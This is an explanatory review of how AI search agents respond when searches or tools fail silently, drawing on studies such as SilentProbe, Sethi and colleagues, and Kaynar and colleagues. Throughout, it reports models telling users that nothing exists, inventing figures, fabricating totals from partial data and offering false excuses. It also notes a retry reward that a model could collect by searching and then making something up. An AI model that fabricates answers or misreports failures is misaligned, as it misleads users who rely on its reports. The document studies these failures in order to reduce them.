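*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of silent failure. It opens with four searches of a commercial database of people and their jobs, all of which returned status code 200 and no error.

| Job level requested | Company size requested | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
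| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (none) | 160,884 |

The database uses the term "vp", so a search for "vice_president" at companies with 51 to 200 employees finds nobody. A model that took the empty result literally would conclude that these companies have no vice presidents.

The last two rows show a different fault. The size range needs a comma, so the database ignored the range written with a hyphen and returned the same 160,884 records as a search with no size limit. Many of them were from companies of the wrong size. This is arguably worse than an empty result, because nothing about the response looks suspicious.

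These faults arise from how providers describe their tools. A tool's schema describes its inputs in a form that software can check automatically. Software can reject "vice_president" and name the alternatives if the schema lists the accepted terms, but not if they appear only in a sentence written for people. Li and colleagues checked 721,320 inputs in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% had a list of accepted values, and 15.2% had any rule that software could check.

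They then tested what happens when a request breaks a rule. For each input, they compared an ordinary request with the same request plus a valid value and the same request plus a slightly altered value. If the altered value returned the same records as the ordinary request, the provider had probably ignored it. They scored 219 altered requests to 27 providers and set aside those that the provider interpreted correctly. Among the rest, providers returned an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained the rule. Where the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 requests failed without an error.

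Next, they gave ordinary tasks to twelve models, including Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3. One input was described as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which names only one of the 18 accepted terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. On two inputs whose descriptions covered the accepted terms far more fully, they made this mistake in only 9 of 178 attempts. When the researchers added the accepted department terms to the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89.

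To see what a user would be told, Li and colleagues also let the models read the results, search again and answer. In 94 of these runs the model ended up with no records, even though the true answers were in the millions:

- In 12% of the runs, the model detected the problem and tried another value.
- In none of them did it recover the missing records.
- In 41%, it told the user that no such people existed.
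- In 12%, it invented a figure.

One model answered that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another gave a figure of 5 to 7 million engineers from memory rather than from the database. Most answers included some caveat, but 28% of runs ended in a flat denial.

Rewording a search that found nothing may not be enough. One model looking for information security staff tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and got nothing each time because the accepted term was "it". Another model removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 records. Removing a filter is a good way to check whether it caused the empty result, but the model must not report the unfiltered records as an answer to the original question.

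The researchers chose tasks that would cause the models to make mistakes, so the 41% and 12% describe what happens after a silent failure, not how often one occurs. On two other providers, the models caused no empty results. One accepted standard language codes such as "en", which the models already knew. The other described a car's condition as "used or new", and when asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" ones all 23 times and got results for the wrong cars.

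These were commercial data interfaces and not mainly web search. The researchers reached them through Monid, a company that resells access to many data providers. They disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and their check of public API descriptions doesn't depend on the company. The results may not carry over to web search, which accepts free text and so has no list of approved terms. The closest equivalent is a filter that restricts a web search to certain sites, which can also return no results when the answer is elsewhere.

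### What repeated failure shows

One failed search may prove little, but several should prove more. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives how much more for an agent that can either search company records or ask the person who gave it the task.

Let p be the probability that the information is findable with the tool, and a the probability that any one search finds it if it is. If the information is findable, k searches in a row fail with probability (1 − a)^k. If it isn't, they always fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the information is findable after k failures is

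p(1 − a)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − a)^k]

Multiplying this by a gives the chance that the next search succeeds:

p·a·(1 − a)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − a)^k]

The next table uses p = 0.8 and a = 0.5.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the information is findable | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
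| 7 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

If finding the answer is worth 50 searches, another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.02. With these numbers, the model should give up after seven failures. Wang and colleagues derive a similar rule, in which an agent with no other work to do searches until it has failed a certain number of times and then asks the person.

The result depends heavily on a, the chance that a single search finds the information if it is findable. If a were only 0.20, three failures would lower the probability that the information is findable from 0.80 to 0.67, rather than to 0.33. Repeated failures with a poor search tool are therefore weak evidence that the information can't be found.

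The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, but near-identical queries aren't, because they return mostly the same pages. Suppose a model sends exactly the same query three times and gets the same results each time. The first failure lowers the chance that the information is findable to 0.67, and the two repeats don't change it. A fourth attempt with that query has almost no chance of success, although the formula gives 0.17. A substantially different query would have a chance of 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33. A model using the formula would therefore overestimate the chance that repeating the query will work, and would conclude too readily that the information doesn't exist. Repeating a query makes sense mainly after a temporary fault, or when the index may have been updated since.

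A model's successive searches overlap a good deal. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a research agent that received ten documents per search. On average, the second search returned 7.6 new documents and the third 6.6, so three searches covered about 24 documents instead of 30. From the eighth search onwards, only 3.9 of the ten were new. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewording a query and resubmitting an earlier one.

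*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) identifies near-identical consecutive queries as the clearest behavioural sign that an agent will fail. This doesn't prove that repetition causes the failures, since a model may also repeat itself because a question is hard. But it is consistent with the calculation, in which a repeated query takes as much effort as a new one and adds almost nothing.

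Rewording a query also doesn't guarantee an independent search. In SilentProbe, "security" and "cybersecurity" both failed for the same reason. If the index doesn't contain the council's website, every wording of the bridge query will fail.

### When silence is evidence that nothing happened

When repeated searches for an event find nothing, it becomes less likely that the search tool can find information about it. But a failed search is evidence that the event didn't happen only if the search would probably have found a report had the event happened. For a search to find a report, someone must have reported the event, the search engine must have indexed the report, and the query must match it.

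Let e be the probability, before searching, that the event happened. Let s be the probability that the search would find a report if it did, which is the product of the chances of those three steps. If the search finds nothing, either the event happened and the search missed it, with probability e(1 − s), or it didn't happen, with probability 1 − e. The chance that it happened anyway is therefore

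e(1 − s) / (1 − es)

When s is 0, this value equals e, and the search has given no information. As s approaches 1, the value falls towards 0. The next table uses 10% for e throughout, and the other inputs are rough guesses.

| Event | Someone reports it | The engine indexes the report | The query matches it | s | Chance that it happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head of a large company left last month | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1% |
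| The head of a large company left in the past hour | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 8% |
| A village footbridge reopened last month | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 9.5% |

An empty result is strong evidence against the resignation last month, but it would be weak evidence against one in the past hour, because most reports would not be in the index yet. For the bridge, the search has barely changed the odds. An empty result is also weak evidence against events that people try to hide, such as a company's loss of customer data.

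Searching a source meant to list every case can raise s close to 1. If a company keeps a complete, current list of its models and a new model isn't on it, the company probably hasn't released that model. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of AI agents, bases part of its score on where the agent searched. For example, one question is whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident at a company. An agent that correctly answers "no" gets full marks only if it also checked the places where such a report would be.

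A web search on a famous subject almost never comes back empty. Thousands of pages match any query about the Riemann hypothesis, so finding nothing means that none of the pages returned mentions a proof. If a model had searched for a proof on 1 November 2026 and found only recent pages that described the problem as open, it would have had good reason to answer that nobody had proved it, because news of an accepted proof would have spread within hours. On the afternoon of 20 November, the same search could easily have missed an announcement made that day. By December a direct query would have found the proof, but a query about the obstacles to a proof might still have returned only older pages, which are no evidence about what happened after they were written.

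## Rewording a query that found nothing

Rewording a query helps only if it changes what made the first one fail. A model looking for the Mill Lane footbridge needs to search for the council's name for it, "River Path crossing 14". Even that search will fail if the model has limited it to a local newspaper's website.

An empty list of results often means that the query was too narrow and the next one should be looser, while a full list of irrelevant pages often means that it was too vague and the next one should be more specific. Models make both mistakes. Anthropic's research agents at first wrote over-specific queries that returned few results, according to a summary on the site learn-anthropic.pages.dev. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, found that an agent called WebSailor often left out details that it had already worked out and that would have narrowed the search.

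### Six changes, in order

If the search tool reported an error, the model should deal with that first. Otherwise it can work through six changes to the query, starting with the quick ones. The later ones tend to need more searches or more knowledge of the subject.

1. Drop a filter or a date. A limit to one website or one month can exclude the answer, and so can a filter in the wrong format. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026) describes an agent that searched a chat workspace with a person's display name in a field that needed an ID. The software returned no results instead of an error, and the agent told its user that a real event had never happened.
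2. Shorten the query. This helps when no page contains all the words. Algolia, a company that sells search software, offers a setting that removes one word at a time and reruns the query until something matches. *Zero Results*, a guide for people who build search engines, recommends removing the least important filters, then the adjectives, and then trying single words.
3. Use another name. The page may use an official title, an abbreviation or a newer name for the same thing.
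4. Split a compound question. Perhaps no page says whether the longest footbridge in a county has reopened, but one page may list the bridges by length and another may list the closures.
5. Search for the page that would hold the answer. A council's list of closures will cover the bridge whatever its current state, so the query doesn't have to guess the answer.
6. Change the language or the source. A notice from a Japanese town may exist only in Japanese. If the search engine doesn't index the council's site, the model has to open the site directly or use another tool.

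The fifth change is especially useful for facts that change often. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* links to a page of prompting advice for that model, but the same address now leads to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. Searching for advice on GPT-5.4 would probably return old summaries of that advice, while searching for OpenAI's current prompting advice could return the GPT-6.2 page even if the model had no information about GPT-6.2.

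### Outdated words in a new query

A model writes its queries from memory, so they can contain old names and dates. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a project that examines how AI tools use the web, recorded some of GPT-4o's queries from March 2026 in *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*. One was "latest developments in EU AI regulation 2023", and the model added "October 2023" to another.

This was a small test of an old model. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* lists ten prompts, which the testers ran a few times, and doesn't give the share of queries that contained an old year. Putting today's date in the prompt should help, but perhaps not completely. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a date, the models usually stated the right year but hardly changed their verb tenses. Models might likewise state the right year but search for an old one, though that experiment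 didn't involve search. Developers could also have software flag any past year that appears in a query but not in the user's question.

Suppose that on 6 December 2026 a user asks "Which public AI model is the strongest?" The model's knowledge ends in June, and it searches a single review site for the best model it remembers and that month. The table shows plausible but hypothetical results for each of the six changes.

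| Change | Query | What it would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| None (one review site only) | Claude Fable 5 strongest public AI model June 2026 | Nothing |
| 1. Drop the site filter and the date | Claude Fable 5 strongest public AI model | Comparisons from early summer in which Fable 5 comes first |
| 2. Shorten | strongest public AI model | Rankings from several different years |
| 3. Use another name | AI model leaderboard | Ranking pages, some of them current |
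| 4. Split | latest Claude model; latest GPT model; and so on | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and their rivals |
| 5. Find the page | Claude models overview | Anthropic's list, which now recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest work |
| 6. Change the source | independent AI model tests | A check on what each company reports about its own model |

The first change is the riskiest because it appears to work. It returns a full page of results that match the model's memory, and if the model stops at the first search that returns anything, it will answer "Claude Fable 5". The model should stop only when it finds a page with the answer as of today.

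The fourth change exposes the error by turning up models the assistant has never heard of. For example, OpenAI's page recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding tasks. With the current names, the assistant can search for a direct comparison of Fable 5.2 and Astra. The old name can also be useful, as long as the query is worded as if the name is out of date. "What replaced Claude Fable 5?" is a good query even if the assistant doesn't know whether anything has.

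### Methods from 2022 and 2023

Several standard methods for improving queries date from 2022 and 2023. Most change the query before the first search rather than after it fails.

The simplest method is to have a language model rewrite the user's message as a query that makes sense alone before searching. If a user has been discussing Claude Fable 5 and asks "Is it still the best one?", the message doesn't specify what "it" is, so the model searches for something like "strongest public AI model" instead. Another method is to search for the answer to a more general "step-back" question first. For "Did Fable 5 beat every rival this autumn?", a step-back question would be "Which AI models came out in 2026?" The answer gives background for the original question, and in this case it would also show that Fable 5 has successors.

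HyDE (short for hypothetical document embeddings) searches with a made-up answer. It relies on search engines that convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A question often looks more like other questions than like the page that answers it. HyDE therefore has a model write one or more passages that might answer the question. If q is the question, d₁ to d_N are the made-up passages and f is the function that produces embeddings, the system searches with the average

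v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1)

The engine returns the real passages whose embeddings are closest to v. The system then discards the made-up passages, so invented details in them do little harm as long as the passages resemble the right page.

The invented details matter more when the answer has changed. A model with a June cutoff would write a passage naming Claude Fable 5 as the strongest model, which would pull the query vector v towards pages about Fable 5. A passage describing a current ranking without naming a winner would be safer.

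Parallel queries are several versions of a query that a system sends at once. It then has to merge the results, and a common way is to give each page a score:

score = sum over the queries of 1 / (60 + the page's rank for that query)

A page that comes third for two queries scores 2/63, or about 0.032. A page that comes first for one query and doesn't appear for the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The method favors pages that several queries return, which helps if the queries differ. If all of them contain "Claude Fable 5", it moves the outdated pages further up. *Harness-1* (2026), a search agent, has a tool that runs up to five queries together, and the agent is instructed to make them diverse.

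### Rewarding a model for trying again

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write better queries. The simplest method rewards the model for a correct final answer, which teaches it to search only indirectly. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models this way and looked for three faults: not searching, sending the same query twice, and sending an invalid query, such as a blank one.

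| Model | Retrieved the answer, runs without a fault | Runs with a fault | Answered correctly, runs without a fault | Runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 43.2% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 37.4% | 56.9% | 17.4% |

Harder questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so the table may overstate what fixing the faults would achieve. The faults also appeared in only a third of the smaller model's runs that failed to retrieve the answer, and in a fifth of the larger model's. Most of the failed searches were valid, distinct queries.

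Wang and colleagues then trained the models in two stages, first rewarding a model if any of the text it retrieved contained the answer, then rewarding it for answering correctly. This cut the smaller model's share of faulty runs from 23% to 7% and raised the share that retrieved the answer from 59.5% to 64.5%. They also tried adding a penalty for faults such as duplicate queries, but the reward alone generally worked better.

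In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) trained a model to keep searching by rewarding each search after its first, but only if it went on to give an answer. Without that condition, it could have collected rewards by searching forever. They also added noise to the search results during training so that the first search failed more often.

They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on documents about a space mission, and tested it on 32 passages they had held back. Its accuracy peaked at 46.9%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for a model trained without the retry reward, a difference of only about seven right answers. Both models fell to 0% as training went on. Beyond a second search, the retry reward required only a complete answer in the right format. A model that searched twice and then made something up would still have earned it, although it would have missed a separate reward for being correct.

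QREF, from October 2026, rewards finding things instead of trying. It is a separate model that rewrites another agent's queries before they reach the search engine. For each training step, Chen and colleagues listed the names that the search ought to turn up. They ran the original queries and the rewritten ones, and scored each name:

- +1 if only the rewritten queries found it
- +0.1 if both sets found it
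- −0.8 if only the original queries found it
- −0.2 if neither did

The reward is the average of the scores for each name. Suppose a step needs three names and the original queries find one of them. A rewrite that keeps that name and adds a second gets (0.1 + 1 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.3. A rewrite that finds none of them gets (−0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = −0.4. If the average is negative and at least half of the rewritten queries return no results, the reward drops to −1.

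On BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-find facts, QREF raised WebSailor's score from 10.8% to 17.6%. It raised the score of a stronger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, from 39.9% to 45.6% while cutting its searches per question from 46 to 20. These gains include the effect of a filter that removes irrelevant results. But when an ordinary small model did the rewriting without special training, Tongyi DeepResearch's score fell to 30.7%.

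Two other projects from October 2026 approach the problem differently. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to notice when it still lacks evidence. By the end of training, the model sent over six distinct queries on average, while with two earlier methods the number fell during training. Most models control only the words of a query, while the system fixes the search method and the number of results. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) trains a model to combine search operations as well, which could matter for searches that fail however the query is worded.

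### Why long searches often fail

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, from August 2026, tested whether models that search longer do better on 830 difficult questions. Six agents searched the same collection of about 100,000 documents with the same search engine. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question.

| Agent | Correct answers | Searches per question (median) | Queries per search turn | Near-identical repeats |
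|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 1.87 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 1.01 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 1.49 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.74 | 0.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 1.00 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% | 33 | 1.00 | 5.0% |

Of the six agents, the best searched least and the worst searched most, but six agents are too few to prove much, so the researchers also compared agents on the same question. Agents that repeated queries more were less likely to find a document containing the answer, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for general differences between the agents. Agents that sent more queries per turn were right more often, and this link remained significant after the same adjustment. Trying several angles before reading any results may stop a model from settling on its first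 idea too early.

Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful runs. Most of the extra searching was useless, since the last new relevant document arrived only about one to seven searches later than in the successful runs. A long search can be a result of failing to find the answer rather than the cause of a wrong one, because a model that finds the answer can stop searching. Cutting off a long search therefore saves money but doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

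On 366 questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. All the agents used the same search engine, so the difference in what they found came from their queries.

It is less clear how much a model should change its wording. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* found that systems that changed their queries more were more accurate. The August study found no such link when it compared agents on the same question, so the earlier result may only mean that stronger models change their queries more. Models tend to stay close to their previous wording. In *ITER*, Chen and colleagues measured how similar queries were in embedding space, where 1 means the same direction. Consecutive queries in a run averaged 0.66, compared with 0.24 for queries from different runs. Some similarity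 is natural, since all the queries in a run are meant to help answer the same question.

### A looser query can answer a different question

Dropping a word from a query can change the question it answers. Without "public", a search for the strongest public AI model may return one that a company has built but not released. Without "strongest", it may return whichever model is newest, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which is as new as Astra but cheaper. In the SilentProbe study, a model that removed a filter got millions of records that answered a much broader question than the user's.

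One way to avoid this is to broaden the query while still answering the original question. Before dropping any search terms, the model lists the conditions in the user's question: an AI model, open to the public, the strongest, as of today. It can then search as broadly as needed and check each page against the list.

QREF's results offer some support for this. Its filter compares every search result with the original question and the agent's current reasoning. On BrowseComp, WebSailor's score rose from 10.8% to 12.9% with better queries alone, to 13.5% with the filter alone, and to 17.6% with both. On a Chinese version of the test, the filter alone lowered the score, which makes sense because a filter can't supply a page that the queries never found.

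### Every wording can share the same mistake

Rewording a query also leaves its hidden assumptions unchanged. One question in the August study gave clues about a US state and asked for its state bird. One clue was that the state bordered a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean the place could be outside the US, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away the clues that didn't fit. After 38 searches it answered with a Himalayan pheasant. Kimi K2.6 used 37 searches to check candidate states one by one, and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird.

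Queries about the Riemann hypothesis have the same problem. A model that finds nothing when it searches for the obstacles to a proof might try "why the Riemann hypothesis is still unsolved" or "partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis", but these also assume that nobody has proved it. A tool like QREF might not help, because it is designed to preserve the agent's intent. Its rules don't allow it to add outside knowledge, so it can't insert an outdated name of its own, but it also can't correct one that the agent supplied.

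*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version of this problem in systems that store facts about a user. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but the two messages share no words or topic. When the stored fact was in the model's input, GPT-5-mini took it into account in 84.0% of the tasks. When a memory system had to retrieve it, the best of six systems scored 14.4%. One of the six was a search agent that could take up to 15 steps, and it retrieved the needed fact in at most 11.2% of the tasks.

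The researchers chose cases where the query gave no hint of the fact, so ordinary web searches should do much better. But they can fail for the same reason. However many times a system rewords a query about macarons, it will get pages about macarons. To find the allergy, it has to search for something else, such as what the user can't eat.

A model can test its assumption by sending at least one query that could prove it wrong. Otherwise, a series of failed searches mostly reflects what the model assumed at the start. If it remembers the Riemann hypothesis as unproven, it could search for "Riemann hypothesis proof verified". If it remembers who a company's chief executive is, it could search for the company's name and "new chief executive", leaving out the name it remembers. Such queries will sometimes bring up false claims, so the model still has to judge the pages it finds.

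### When to stop

As before, a model looking for an answer worth 50 searches should stop once the next search has less than a 2% chance of success. The formula in the last section gives that chance after a series of equally promising searches. It doesn't fit the six changes to the query, because each one tests a different possible cause of the empty result.

Let q₁ be the chance, before any rewording, that the first change will work, q₂ the chance that the second is the one needed, and so on. After m changes have failed, the chance that the next one works is

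q₍m+1₎ / (1 − q₁ − … − q₍m₎)

The next table is based on rough guesses about the footbridge, including a 20% chance that no search will find the answer, and on the assumption that each change works whenever it addresses the real cause.

| Next change | Chance at the start that this is the one needed | Chance that it works once the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drop a filter or a date | 20% | 20% |
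| 2. Shorten the query | 20% | 25% |
| 3. Use another name | 15% | 25% |
| 4. Split the question | 10% | 22% |
| 5. Find the page that would hold the answer | 10% | 29% |
| 6. Change the language or source | 5% | 20% |
| None left | 20% | 0% |

The chance that the next search succeeds stays between 20% and 29% until the model has tried all six changes, then drops to zero. If its searches test different causes, a model that treated every failure as lowering the next search's chance would give up too early. If the answer is worth 50 searches, the model should try all six changes and then stop. If it is worth only three, none of the changes is worth trying. When the changes all take about the same effort, the model should try the likeliest first, which is the order in the table.

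In a real search, the second name a model tries may also be wrong, so a promising change can deserve a second attempt. For a long search with many attempts, the repeated-failure formula is a better guide, and the August study provides figures for it. GLM 5.1 found a document containing the answer within five searches on 52% of the questions, and eventually on 86%. These results fit a 0.86 chance that the answer is findable and a 0.17 chance that any one search finds it. With those numbers, if an answer is worth 50 searches, the model should stop after 21 failures. The researchers separately estimated that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each agent's correct answers.

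The formula isn't exact. It predicts that after 25 searches GLM 5.1 would be within about one point of its final 86%, but all six agents were still 4–10 points short of their final figures. Some questions are harder than others, so the ones still unanswered after 25 searches have a lower chance of success per search. The questions in this study were also very difficult, and for an everyday question 21 failed searches would be far too many.

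OpenAI's advice to developers allows for much less searching. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests a "retrieval budget", in which the model starts with one broad search and searches again only for a good reason, such as a missing fact. *GPT-5.4 Prompt Guide Essentials* (2026), a summary of an earlier OpenAI guide, recommends that a model whose search comes back empty try at least one or two different strategies before concluding that there is nothing to find. With the guesses in the table, two changes would find the answer 40% of the time, which is only half of the cases in which a search could find it. Two changes may be enough for a casual question about a bridge, but not for one about a voting deadline or a child's medicine.

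## What models do when a search fails

When a model has run out of useful searches, it still has to answer the user. Suppose none of its queries has shown whether the Mill Lane footbridge has reopened. Sethi and colleagues sort the possible answers into four types, based on whether the model gives a value, whether it warns that the value may be wrong, and whether its reason for withholding a value is true.

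| Response | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the answer and gives the real reason | "My searches found nothing about whether the bridge has reopened." |
| False excuse | Withholds the answer and invents a reason | "I'm not able to look up footpath closures." |
| Hedged value | Gives an answer with a warning | "The bridge may have reopened, but I couldn't confirm it." |
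| Fabrication | Gives an answer without a warning | "The bridge reopened on 14 November." |

A false excuse usually does less harm than a fabrication, but it still misleads. A user who believes the assistant can't look up closures has no reason to ask again next week, when a search may find the council's notice. Sethi and colleagues call both responses dishonest, which describes the answer rather than any intention behind it.

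Fabrication includes presenting garbled data as an answer as well as making something up. If a bank's system returns "#Zx!!" instead of a balance, the answer "Your balance is #Zx!!" counts as a fabrication, and so does treating a missing number as zero.

The four responses don't include answering from memory, because the test questions were about fictional accounts, patients and flights that no model could know about. When a model searches the web, it often already knows the answer. If a search for the date of Riemann's hypothesis fails, a model that answers "1859" from memory fabricates nothing unless it also says that the search confirmed the date.

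The models almost always either reported the failure or stated a value without any warning. The other two responses were very rare. Only one of 5,111 answers in the tests was a hedged value, and only one of 688 in the main test was a false excuse.

### How rarely search products declined

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Its researchers gave each product passages from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

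ChatGPT never declined to answer. It misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer instead of declining. Grok 3 also invented web addresses, and 154 of its links led to error pages.

Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. This doesn't necessarily show better judgement, because it should have been able to find many of the articles it declined to name. None of the 20 publishers blocked the program that collects pages for Copilot, and the researchers had chosen only passages whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

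The audit is almost two years old, the researchers ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation. But its result is consistent with NewsGuard's finding that, in August 2025, ten chatbots did not decline any of its prompts about false claims.

### Failures that leave something to report

Sethi and colleagues tested which kinds of failure lead to dishonest answers. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 invented internal systems, such as those for a bank's accounts and a hospital's test results. Their software forced the model to call a tool and then returned one of eight kinds of unusable response, however often the model retried. The main results cover Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide.

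The researchers used two main prompts. One resembled a prompt a company might write and instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The other was neutral and left that instruction out. The table shows the share of dishonest answers, with 86 questions in each row.

| What the tool returned | Company-style prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
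| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A time-out error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

When the tool returned an error, the model almost always reported it. The 45.3% figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes answers that merely repeat the placeholder, such as "Your balance is [REDACTED]", from which a customer can see that something went wrong.

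Outdated and empty results are the closest to what happens in a web search. With the company-style prompt, empty results led to seven dishonest answers and outdated information led to 16. With the neutral prompt, outdated information led to only six. Telling a model to rely on the tool's value may therefore be harmful when that value is old.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 longer tasks, which had several steps each and used real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers set one tool to fail in one of nine ways, but every task had another route to a correct result. The next table shows how 2,100 runs ended.

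| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

More capable agents did not always fabricate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed almost as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

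The kind of failure mattered more than the choice of agent. The agents fabricated in 15% of runs when the operating system denied permission to read a file, and in 38% when a tool returned only part of the data without reporting an error. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of 32,000.00, when the correct figure was $48,750.

To check that the returned data caused this, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail at the same point in 27 tasks and changed only what the call returned. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable.

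Cut-off data was the most dangerous fault in this test, though it was the safest silent failure in the Gemini test. This is probably because the Gemini test cut off each response before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas a model can still calculate a total from half a sales table. The danger seems to depend on whether a failure leaves something that can pass for an answer, such as a garbled value, an old record, half a table or a page of irrelevant search results.

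Agents seldom questioned partial or malformed data from a tool. In 91% of runs with such data, they repeated the call at most once. A repeat would have returned damaged data again, so they needed to notice the problem and try another source.

### A search tool that can report a miss

Since models usually report the failures that a tool signals, one remedy is to have the search tool signal a miss. Chandradevan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the Wikipedia index described earlier. They ran 257 real Google queries and 300 questions that each require two linked facts, once with the full index and once with the answer removed from it. To remove the answer, they deleted the articles containing it, typically about 30 passages, and any other passage in which it appeared. A right answer could then come only from the model's memory.

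In that second run, the researchers replaced the tool's usual output with one of five responses:

- a bare code, `NULL_RESULT`
- an empty list
- an explanation that the search found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information
- the same explanation, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown"
- the usual passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant

The researchers did not tell the models beforehand that the tool could respond in these ways. For comparison, they also tested the ordinary tool with an added instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results contained no supporting evidence.

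The next table shows how often six of the seven agents abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, extra sentence in prompt | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 23% | 30% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
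| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took only some of the tests and behaved much like Sonnet 5.5. On the Google queries, it abstained 5% of the time with the ordinary tool and 7% after an explanation.

The explanation reduced the two Qwen models' wrong answers from 72% to 3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 50% to 26%, and to 12% with the added advice.

These three models abstained on about 79% of the questions when the search returned either the bare code or the empty list, compared with 84% for the explanation and 92% for the explanation with advice. The empty list led to abstention much more often here than in SilentProbe, perhaps because "none" is a plausible answer to SilentProbe's question of how many people hold a job but not to the question of who wrote a song. The warning above the usual passages had little effect. The models mostly continued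 to use the passages they could see, abstaining on 29% of the questions compared with 24% for the ordinary tool.

These figures depend on the tool always detecting when the answer is missing, as it did in this experiment. With the low-compute detector based on ranking scores, Qwen3 8B's abstention rate rose only from 14% to 26%. With a language model as the judge, it reached 55%, but the judge also rejected good searches.

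Those false alarms hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 most because it sends several queries per question, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. On the two-fact questions that the index could answer, Haiku received at least one false refusal 52% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. A real search tool would therefore need a much better detector for its refusals to produce close to 97% abstention without losing good answers.

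### Answering from memory instead

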